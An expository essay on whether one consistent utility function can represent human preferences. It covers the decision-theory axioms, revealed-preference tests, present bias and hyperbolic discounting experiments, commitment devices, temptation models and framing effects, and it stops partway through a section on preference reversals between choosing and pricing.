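# Whether a single consistent utility function can capture human preferences that change with time and circumstance

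## What a utility function is, and what it means for preferences to be consistent

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the option a person prefers always gets the higher number. Economists use utility functions to model what consumers buy. Decision theorists use them to work out what someone should choose when the results are uncertain, and many utilitarian philosophers, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, use the same mathematics. The standard treatment gives each person one function. But people's preferences change with the time of day, their age and how the options are described, and scholars in all three fields disagree about what this implies for the idea of a utility function.

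Suppose a woman can spend her free evening practising the piano or watching television. At breakfast she would rather practise. At nine at night, having learned nothing new about either, she would rather watch television. A utility function must give the higher number to the option she prefers, so no single assignment of numbers to these two options can represent her preferences at both times. Anyone who wants to keep one function must treat one of her rankings as a lapse, describe the options in finer detail so that she is no longer ranking the same two things, or let the numbers depend on the hour, which comes close to giving her two functions.

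### Rankings and numbers

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above, below or level with another. It doesn't indicate how much she likes either option on its own. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

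Completeness is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, but she is not indifferent either. She would rather sing with a $100 bonus than without one, so if she were indifferent between the careers, the bonus would make her prefer singing to being an astronaut. It does not, so she has no ranking of the two. Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, calls the idea that a person can rank all her possible actions the "single utility assumption" and explains that economists want it because, without a ranking, it is hard to understand what choosing among alternatives means, or when a rearrangement of resources has made someone better off.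 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most decision theorists settle for the weaker requirement that a rational person could fill any gaps in her ranking without breaking the other conditions, as Jane could.

Transitivity fails when a ranking runs in a circle, and an attentive person can arrive at a circle quite innocently. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Between boxes 1 and 2 she notices a difference only in the red balls, and box 1 has the nicer one. Between boxes 2 and 3 only the green balls differ noticeably, in favour of box 2. Between boxes 3 and 1 only the blue balls do, in favour of box 3. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. A utility function *u* for her would need

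u(1) > u(2), u(2) > u(3) and u(3) > u(1).

The first two inequalities give u(1) > u(3), which contradicts the third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her first two preferences but not the last, and any other choice of numbers also fails to fit at least one. The woman with the piano is a shorter case, because her breakfast and nine o'clock rankings together form a circle of two options.

For a finite set of options, a matching utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Such a ranking puts the options in a line, perhaps with ties, and one can then number the places. With infinitely many options, the two conditions may not be enough. In Gérard Debreu's classic counterexample from 1954, a person ranks bundles of two goods by the quantity of the first and looks at the second only to break ties. If quantities can vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers matches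 her ranking.

These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If 1, 2 and 3 represent a person's ranking of three options, so do 1, 2 and 900.

### Measuring strength of preference

Ordinal numbers are no use for decisions under uncertainty, because their averages are meaningless. If one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but now the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating it requires numbers that also reflect how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another.

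John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive numerical utilities from preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

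The method works only for a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms stated by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure things. The third, continuity, requires that for any three lotteries, she ranks some mixture of the best and the worst equal to the middle one. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes her ranking of them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

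If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, compares it to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure with different scales and zero points. All four axioms can be disputed. Goods that seem impossible to compare count against completeness, outcomes of infinite value against continuity, and some common forms of caution about risk against independence.

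For a person whose preferences change, the theorem's scope matters more than any of those disputes. The axioms apply only to preferences held at the same time. The woman with the piano may satisfy all four at breakfast and again at nine. The theorem then yields a utility function for each occasion, but the two functions need not agree. Time inconsistency means ranking two dated options one way in advance and the other way later, without having learned anything new. It therefore breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Anyone who considers it a fault needs a further principle linking earlier preferences to later ones.

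### Testing for a utility function in purchases

Economists usually observe purchases, made on different dates at different prices, rather than a consumer's ranking of options, and ask whether a single utility function could explain them all. Sydney Afriat answered that question in 1967, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that has followed from his theorem.

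Suppose there are two goods, and (2, 4) means a bundle of two units of the first and four of the second. A person makes two purchases.

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8, for (4, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8, for (2, 4) |

On the first occasion, she chose (2, 4) when she could have bought (4, 2) and kept 2 in change. She could also have spent part of that change on a little more of both goods, say (4.5, 2.5) at a cost of 9.5. If her utility rises with quantity, (4.5, 2.5) is better for her than (4, 2), and since she chose (2, 4) over (4.5, 2.5), (2, 4) must also be better than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that (4, 2) is better than (2, 4), so no utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

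The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. A person reveals a preference for one bundle over another when she buys the first even though the second cost no more, and the preference is strict if the second cost less. Her purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of revealed preferences that includes at least one strict preference leads from a bundle back to itself. Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity must satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the more surprising converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous utility function that rises with quantity accounts for all of them.

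His proof shows how to construct the function. If she instead buys (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1), each bundle costs 10 when she buys it and would have cost 14 on the other occasion. Neither purchase shows which bundle she prefers, so GARP holds. One utility function that fits her choices assigns the bundle (*a*, *b*) the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 10 and 2*a* + *b* − 10. Both purchases score 0, and nothing she could have afforded on either occasion scores higher.

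The requirement that utility rise with quantity matters because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases, since a person indifferent between all things might buy anything. Even with this requirement, some data cannot fail the test. If the woman in the table had been rich enough on the second day to afford everything she could afford on the first with money to spare, and had spent her whole budget each day, her two purchases could not have violated GARP, whatever she bought. A violation rules out a single unchanging utility function that rises with quantity, but it has more than one possible explanation. The woman may have chosen carelessly, or she may have come to like the first good better between one purchase and the next, in which case each purchase was the best available to her by the preferences she had that day.

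### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

A person can change her choice without changing what she wants. Suppose a woman going for a walk assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, the values used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella example. She thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent, so leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and taking it has 5. She leaves it. Then she hears a forecast that puts the chance at 60 per cent. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and taking it still has 5, so she takes it. The same utility function accounts for both choices, because only her estimate of the chance of rain changed.

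If the forecast stays at 60 per cent but she comes to mind the rain less, the three outcomes might have utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she leaves it. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but carrying the umbrella is now a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, rather than halfway. No change of scale or zero point turns the old numbers into the new ones, so her preferences have changed and the old function no longer represents them.

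An observer who sees only that she took the umbrella yesterday and left it today cannot tell whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker relied on this kind of ambiguity in 1977, when they argued that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising are all compatible with stable preferences and changing information, prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences doubts that this strategy can cover every case, since the formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong restrictions. After a change of belief, the old utilities and the new probabilities together determine what she should now prefer, but after a change of preference, the old utilities may not determine her new ranking. If she used to rank three mustards A, B, C and now likes C better than A, her new ranking could be C, A, B or C,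 B, A, and the old ranking doesn't determine which.

### Three separate questions

"Does she have a utility function?" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about changing preferences comes from running them together.

The theorems above show that a suitable function exists for a ranking that meets the conditions, but not for one that contains a circle. A function can therefore represent the ranking that the woman with the piano has at breakfast, and another can represent her ranking at nine, but no function can represent the two rankings pooled.

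Whether people have such a function depends partly on whether their preferences meet the conditions, and researchers have long observed that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory. It also depends on what utility is, which would be in dispute even if everyone did conform. Some theorists take utility to be something real, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing preferences down. A good argument for the second view is that the same preferences can fit both someone who maximises expected utility and someone who does something else, if we attribute suitably odd beliefs to the latter. Being able to represent a person's preferences with a function therefore does not prove that she has the function in her mind.

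Whether people ought to have a consistent utility function is a question about rationality. Evidence of how they behave cannot answer it, just as common errors in arithmetic do not affect what the correct sum is. The best-known argument that they ought to have one is the money pump, in which a person with inconsistent preferences could accept each trade in a series and end up with what she started with but less money.

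### Utilitarianism and deontology

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now mostly use the word to mean a measure of preference, so maximising one's own utility function is different from utilitarianism, despite the similar wording.

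A person who maximises her own utility function does what she most prefers. That need not be selfish, since she may prefer giving to charity over buying an expensive dinner, or her own death over her child's. If she prefers to ruin her neighbour, her function will reflect that too. A utilitarian would say she should count her neighbour's welfare equally with her own, whatever she prefers.

Utilitarians also need to add utility across people, and individual utility functions do not provide a way to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's decision theory entry gives the example of two people who rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam the same way and agree about every lottery over them, although one sees Cardiff as a dream come true and the other sees it as the least bad of three poor options. Each person's function has its own arbitrary zero and scale, so the sum of their utilities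 is meaningless until someone justifies a common unit. This problem is most serious for preference utilitarians, who count the satisfaction of preferences as welfare. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi connects expected utility to a utilitarian sum, but only with further assumptions.

Deontology is the view that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the total value of their results. In a standard case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who are dying. If there are no other consequences, a utilitarian has to approve, but most deontologists would forbid it. Many go further and accept constraints, which are rules against doing an act even to prevent more acts of the same kind. Under such a rule, the surgeon may not commit one murder to stop five other people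 from each committing one.

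## Preferences that reverse as time passes

Anyone deciding how much to save or when to start a diet has to weigh the near future against the more distant future. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens when a person makes the best plan she can today and can reconsider it later. He concluded that she will generally abandon the plan, even if her expectations about her income and future desires prove correct, because the passing of time alone changes how much weight she puts on each date.

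### How discounting produces reversals

In Strotz's model, a person assigns a utility to what she consumes at each date, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. At time τ, she values a plan that gives her consumption C(t) at each time t at

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt.

Here u is the utility of consuming that much at that time, and λ is the weight, which depends only on how far the date is from the moment of judgment. The utility u also depends on t because the calendar date itself can matter. In Strotz's example, he may value a glass of champagne more on his birthday than on other days. This extra value is the same whether the birthday is months away or tomorrow, and only λ changes as the day approaches.

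Three formulas for the weight dominate the literature. With time divided into days, they are as follows.

| Type of discounting | Weight on today | Weight on a date *d* days away |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | δ^*d* |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1/(1 + *kd*) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) | 1 | βδ^*d* |

Under exponential discounting, each further day of delay multiplies the weight a person gives to an outcome by the same factor δ, which is usually a little below 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first day of delay reduces the weight a lot, and each later day reduces it proportionally less. The quasi-hyperbolic formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson popularised in 1997, approximates this pattern by applying one extra factor β to everything except the present. A β below 1 represents present bias, the extra weight a person gives to the present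 over all later times.

Suppose a woman with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 can have a reward worth 10 units of utility on one day or a reward worth 12 on the next. While both days are still in the future, the rewards are worth 7 and 8.4 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the first day arrives, the smaller reward is worth its full 10 and the larger one is still worth 8.4, so she takes the smaller one, even though she has learned nothing new and the rewards haven't changed.

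An exponential discounter never reverses her preference in this way, however impatient she is. If her δ is 0.9, the larger reward is worth 10.8 to her on the first day, and she waits for it. If her δ is 0.8, it is worth 9.6, and she takes the smaller reward, as she had planned. Thirty days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, δ^30, so their order is the same.

Exponential discounting is the only formula that prevents these reversals, provided the weight depends only on distance from the present. Suppose D(*d*) is the weight on a date *d* days away. Seen from today, the weight on day 11 relative to day 10 is D(11)/D(10). Tomorrow, those dates will be 10 and 9 days away, so their relative weight will be D(10)/D(9). If the two ratios differ, a person will reverse their ranking of any day-10 and day-11 rewards whose utility ratio (day 10 to day 11) lies between them. To rule out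 every such reversal, the ratio must be the same for each successive pair of days. If that ratio is δ, then since D(0) is 1, D(1) must be δ, D(2) must be δ², and so on. Strotz proved the equivalent result for continuous time.

Hyperbolic discounting fails the test because the preference for the larger reward weakens gradually as the rewards approach. If *k* is 0.25, a hyperbolic discounter facing the rewards of 10 and 12 prefers the larger one ten days before the smaller is due, valuing it at 3.2 and the smaller at 2.9. One day before the smaller reward is due, she is indifferent, since both are worth 8. On the day itself, she prefers the smaller one, which is worth 10 to her, while the larger is worth 9.6. In the beta-delta model, the preference switches only when the smaller reward becomes immediate.

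Strotz supposed that most people are born with weights that favour the near future more than exponential weights would, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their weights were exponential. He supported this with everyday observations, such as resolutions that always start next month, but not with measurements.

### Three properties that experiments tend to confuse

In many experiments on present bias, participants answer all the questions on one day. A participant chooses between $100 now and $105 in a week, and then between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five. If she chooses the $100 in the first case but the $105 in the second, the researchers infer that she will change her mind four weeks later. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) showed that this inference needs a further assumption, which researchers can test by returning after four weeks and asking her to choose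 again between $100 now and $105 in a week.

The experimenter can then compare the participant's three answers. Stationarity means that, on any given day, delaying both payments equally doesn't change how she ranks them, so her two answers on the first day agree. Time invariance means that her ranking depends on how far away the payments are, not on the date she is asked, so her answers about immediate money agree on the two occasions. Time consistency means that her advance choice between weeks four and five agrees with her choice when week four comes. Any two of these properties imply the third, because each makes one pair of answers match, and if two pairs match, the remaining pair must match too.

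Strotz's preference for champagne on his birthday is time consistent but not stationary. He can prefer champagne on his birthday to a slightly better bottle the day after, and reverse that ranking if both are delayed by a week. But he never changes his mind about what to drink on his birthday. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues from such examples that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, but stationarity has none. The distinction also matters for groups that average their members' discount rates, since Millner (2018) showed that such a group's choices can be time consistent without being time invariant.

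Halevy ran his test in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, which students had to attend anyway, so they could collect later payments without extra trouble. They chose between $100 sooner and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices for $10. Their choices showed the smallest later payment for which each student would wait. Halevy repeated the questions after four weeks in the main experiment and, without warning the students beforehand, after five weeks in a second experiment. The table gives the results for the $100 choices.

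| Properties the student's choices satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment 48 per cent of students were time consistent, and in the second 42 per cent were. If a difference of $1 counts as no change, the figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent. The textbook present-biased person, who always favours the present and has the same attitude to delay every week, belongs in the fourth row. Only 3 of the 12 students in that row in the main experiment were biased towards the present, although 5 of the 6 in the second were. The standard theory has more difficulty explaining the students in the third row, who showed no sign of inconsistency on the first day but later changed their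 minds.

Of the 61 students in the main experiment who changed their minds, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that chance could produce. However, small sums and a one-week delay may not tempt many people, and money has another drawback as a test of impatience.

### Snacks, Greek letters and Tetris

A person's choice of payment date may not show when she wants to consume. Someone offered $100 today or $110 next week can choose the $110, borrow $100 to spend today, and keep what is left after interest. If she can borrow and lend freely, her choice depends on the interest rate she faces, even if she is desperate to spend at once. A student with no cash and no credit may take the $100 because she has no other way to spend today, without being any more present-biased than her richer classmates. Halevy found signs of this among 25 students who always took the immediate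 $100 on one of the two occasions. Only 4 of them made the same choices on both.

Experiments with food avoid the problem because people can't borrow against a future snack. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, to be delivered in a week. The experimenters then returned with all the snacks and, without mentioning the earlier choices, asked what each person wanted now. They varied whether people made each choice just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry.

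About half the employees chose fruit in advance. On the day, 62 to 82 per cent of them switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on the timing of the two choices. Only 0 to 8 per cent of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Random changes of mind would not be so lopsided. Hunger affected the choices, but a change in appetite cannot be the whole explanation, because the reversal also appeared among people who had just eaten lunch on both occasions and among those who were hungry on both.

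Read and van Leeuwen attributed the reversal to the timing of the snacks' effects, which lets present bias influence the choice even though both snacks would arrive at the same moment. Suppose the healthy snack gives 25 units of utility when eaten and 200 later, the unhealthy one gives 100 and 100, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. At the moment of eating, the unhealthy snack's discounted utility is higher, at 150 against 125. If both are still a day off, every effect lies in the future and the healthy snack's is higher, at 112.5 against 100.

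Later studies found the same tendency, but weaker. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) describes a Dutch experiment in which about half the participants said they would pick an apple or a banana, and 27 per cent switched to a candy bar or a waffle when the snacks came a week later. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* reports field experiments in which lunch orders contained about 5 per cent fewer calories when customers had to order well ahead, a marginally significant difference. Advance orders contained about 10 per cent fewer calories than orders for immediate eating.

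In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used unpleasant work to test for the bias and also measure its size. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurry Greek letters and playing Tetris, and analysed the 80 who finished with usable answers. In week 1, participants divided the tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at various exchange rates, with each extra task in week 2 saving between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers, and a random draw then selected one of their allocations for them to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, regardless of how they had divided the tasks.

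Participants assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to week 2 when choosing a week ahead than when week 2 had arrived. Most of them also allocated money between dates, and for those choices the estimate of β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, was 0.974. For choices with a three-week delay alone, the estimate was 0.988, which was not distinguishable from 1. So a person may appear consistent when allocating money but not when allocating work.

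Halevy doubted that effort and money differ this much. The participants made their advance decisions in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the random draw was more likely to select the later decisions. Either difference might have shifted the answers. He noted that in a follow-up with equal odds, the reversal was significant only at high exchange rates.

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the articles used the same method, in which people divided money or work between dates. The average β was a little below 1, with large differences between studies. Present bias was stronger for effort and other non-monetary rewards than for money, but they also found signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias, and correcting for this reduced the difference. The evidence supports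 a modest average bias that varies widely between people, and it does not justify treating 0.7 or any other value of β as true of everyone.

### Uncertainty and complexity

Doubt that a promised reward will arrive can look like present bias. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that an experimenter is perfectly reliable or that he has a 50 per cent chance each day of disappearing with the money. She takes 10 now over 12 tomorrow, because a 75 per cent chance of getting the 12 has an expected value of only 9. But if the rewards are due in ten and eleven days, she prefers to wait for the 12, because an experimenter who is still around on day ten is almost certainly the reliable kind. These two choices, both made on the first day, violate stationarity, even though she will still prefer to wait if day ten comes and he is there.

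Up to 13 per cent of Halevy's students fit this pattern. It does not explain the students who really did change their minds, and a substantial group of them remained after excluding those who seemed short of cash. Uncertainty can also hide present bias. Many experiments carry out only one decision, chosen at random, so no choice has a certain consequence. Reddinger (2025) had people divide thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks. Some of them made decisions whose consequences were both immediate and certain. The study found far more present bias when the consequence was certain.

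Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea proposed a different explanation, that people find delayed rewards hard to evaluate. In their experiments, participants valued immediate payments that would first be reduced by a fixed percentage a stated number of times. Nobody had to wait, so impatience could not affect the answers, and correct arithmetic would have given an exponential curve. The valuations were hyperbolic instead, falling too steeply over the first few steps and too little over later ones. People who made larger errors of this kind also discounted real delays more hyperbolically.

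This is good evidence against inferring a discount function directly from people's answers about money, but it explains reversals between two occasions less well. Choosing between an apple and a Mars bar takes no arithmetic, and Augenblick and colleagues posed the same arithmetic in week 1 and week 2, so difficulty alone does not obviously explain why participants put off more work the second time. Complexity may well explain much of the discount curve's shape over long delays, but some real present bias may remain. The economist Matthew Gibson found that present bias cannot be the only source of inconsistency in effort experiments, and that his results fit a model in which people are also too optimistic.

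### Naive, sophisticated and resolute people

The consequences of a reversal depend on whether the person expects it. A naive person believes she will carry out her present plan, while a sophisticated person predicts her later choices correctly and plans around them. Suppose the woman with rewards of 10 and 12 must make an effort today to get access to them later, and she counts that effort as a loss of 7.5. If she is naive, she makes the effort because she expects to wait for the larger reward, which she values at 8.4 today. When the time comes, she takes the smaller one, which was worth only 7 to her when she made the effort. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she will take the smaller reward and doesn't make the effort.

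Strotz described two strategies for someone who foresees such a reversal. One is precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. His epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz himself chose to have his nine-month academic salary spread over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The woman in the example would give up as much as 1.4 units of utility today for a device that forced her to wait, because it would raise the utility she expects from 7 to 8.4.

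The other strategy is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will follow. It avoids broken plans, but it can make things worse. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave an example in 1999 in which a person can see a film on only one of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. A naive person keeps planning to see it but gives in on the third Saturday, when 8 now beats 6.5. A sophisticated person knows she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting for the third film is worth only 4 to her, so she would see the second film for 5. On the first Saturday, waiting for the second film is worth only 2.5, so she sees the first film for 3, the worst of the four.

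Demand for commitment is moderate. In the second half of the study by Augenblick and colleagues, participants could choose whether their advance allocation had a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of counting. When the higher chance was free, 59 per cent chose it, and they tended to be the people whose earlier choices had shown present bias. Few would pay anything for it. Halevy cites field studies in which 35 per cent of workers accepted a pay scheme that bound them and 11 per cent of smokers took up a savings account designed to make them quit. Strotz thought precommitment was not more common because people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities want to keep their options open. Gibson's results suggest that some people also forgo commitment because they are too optimistic about their later behaviour to see much need for it.

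The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and later follows it because she made it, with no device to bind her. The woman in the example waits and gets the 12 without paying for a lock. But when the day comes, she values the smaller reward at 10 and the larger at 8.4, so either she acts against her current preference or having a plan has changed that preference. Strotz rejected acting against current preference because he thought it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it was once the best one, though he saw nothing irrational in the conflict between earlier and later preferences.

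Experiments cannot easily identify resolute people. A student who remembers her answer from four weeks ago and sticks to it counts as time consistent in Halevy's data, even if she would now rather have the money sooner. Read and van Leeuwen did find a hint that plans may influence later choices. The employees they studied leaned towards what they had chosen in advance, although the researchers noticed this only after the fact and suggested it for further research.

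### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who did much of the early work on hyperbolic discounting, explained how people can exercise willpower without acting against their current preferences. In his account, people adopt personal rules, such as never drinking before dinner, and see each choice as evidence about how they will choose on similar occasions. A drink today then also puts at risk the benefits of staying sober on all later days.

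Suppose the woman in the earlier example will face the choice between 10 and 12 three times, well spaced, and treats all three as a single choice. On the first day, taking the smaller reward every time is worth 10 + 7 + 7 = 24, and waiting every time is worth 8.4 + 8.4 + 8.4 = 25.2. So she waits, although she would take the 10 if the choice stood alone. With only two choices, she would still take the smaller rewards, which would be worth 17 compared with 16.8 for waiting. In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found a similar effect in students, who chose larger, later rewards more often when a single choice settled a whole series.

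The rule works only while she believes that breaking it today would lead her to break it again. If she could take the 10 today and still wait on the other two occasions, she would get 10 + 8.4 + 8.4 = 26.8, more than the 25.2 she gets by waiting all three times. So she always has a motive to find an exception, such as a birthday or a hard week. Ainslie concluded that rules with clear boundaries last longer, and that total abstinence is easier for many drinkers than moderation, because "one drink" is easier to define than "not too many". But someone who treats every small lapse as a precedent can become rigid and miss pleasures she would not regret.

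### A stable ranking of menus

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a single ranking can represent a person's wish to restrict her own later choices. It ranks menus, meaning the sets of options from which she will later choose, so representing the wish doesn't require two conflicting rankings, one for now and one for later.

In standard theory, a menu is as good as the best option on it, so removing an option can never help. Gul and Pesendorfer allowed a person to prefer the smaller menu. They kept completeness, transitivity and versions of continuity and independence, and added an axiom they called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them must rank no higher than A and no lower than B. They proved that a ranking satisfying these axioms has a utility function of the form

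U(A) = max [u(*x*) + v(*x*)] − max v(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over the options in A. The function u measures how good an option would be if it were the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. From a given menu, she chooses the option with the highest u + v, and the difference between the temptation of her choice and that of the most tempting option is the cost of self-control.

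Suppose waiting has a u of 8.4 and a v of 0, and taking the smaller reward has a u of 7 and a v of 1. A menu with only waiting on it is worth 8.4. When both options are available, waiting still has the higher sum of u and v, 8.4 against 8, so she waits, but having to resist temptation lowers the menu's value by 1, to 7.4. She would therefore pay to have the temptation removed even though she would not give in to it, which the model of a sophisticated present-biased person cannot explain. If the smaller reward's v is 3 instead of 1, its sum is 10 against 8.4, so she gives in, and the menu is worth 7, the same as if waiting had never been available.

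A person can therefore want commitment and still have a stable, complete and transitive ranking. The woman in this example can rank her menus the same way every day, and nobody has to decide which of two successive selves is the real one. But her ranking of the options themselves still depends on whether she uses u or u + v, and when she gives in, the two rankings disagree just as her advance and same-day rankings did. The theorem also does not apply to a naive person, who sees no need for commitment and whose choice of menus therefore reveals no temptation.

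Some sensible people also violate set betweenness. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini gave the example of a dieter who wants to eat broccoli and does not know whether she will crave chocolate or crisps. Having both snacks on the menu is more likely to tempt her than having just one, so she may rank a menu of all three foods below broccoli with chocolate and below broccoli with crisps. A person who wants to keep her options open can violate the axiom in the other direction, by ranking a combined menu above both of its parts. To represent these people, the formula needs additional functions for the cravings or tastes they might turn out to have.

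## Preferences that depend on circumstance

A dieter who craves chocolate on one day and crisps on another has preferences that vary with the state of her body. A person's ranking can also vary with the wording of the options, the other options on offer, and whether she must choose between two things or put a price on each. Even when no time passes, such preferences rule out a single utility function for the same reason that reversals over time do, unless a theorist can justify treating the circumstance as part of the option.

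### Wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the results described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two programmes were the same as before, but only 22 per cent of this group chose the one with the certain result.

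Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not observe any individual student reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, about half or more of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by proposing that people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 200 is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people would choose the certain result. If losses follow the same curve, 400 deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so people would choose the gamble. A utility function that depends only on how many people are alive at the end cannot produce this pattern, because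 that number is the same in both versions.

In 2014, a project led by the psychologist Richard Klein repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. The effect also appears in medical decisions. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people considered surgery more attractive relative to radiation therapy when they read the chances of living rather than dying.

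Researchers disagree about whether the two versions of the disease problem mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he put "exactly" before the numbers. Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found that it persisted when they removed the ambiguity. Ambiguous wording may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

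### Choosing and pricing

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and the other gave a one-in-three chance of winning $16, with a small loss for not winning either bet. Later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 73 per cent set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Few made the opposite switch. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that when people answer in dollars, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds.

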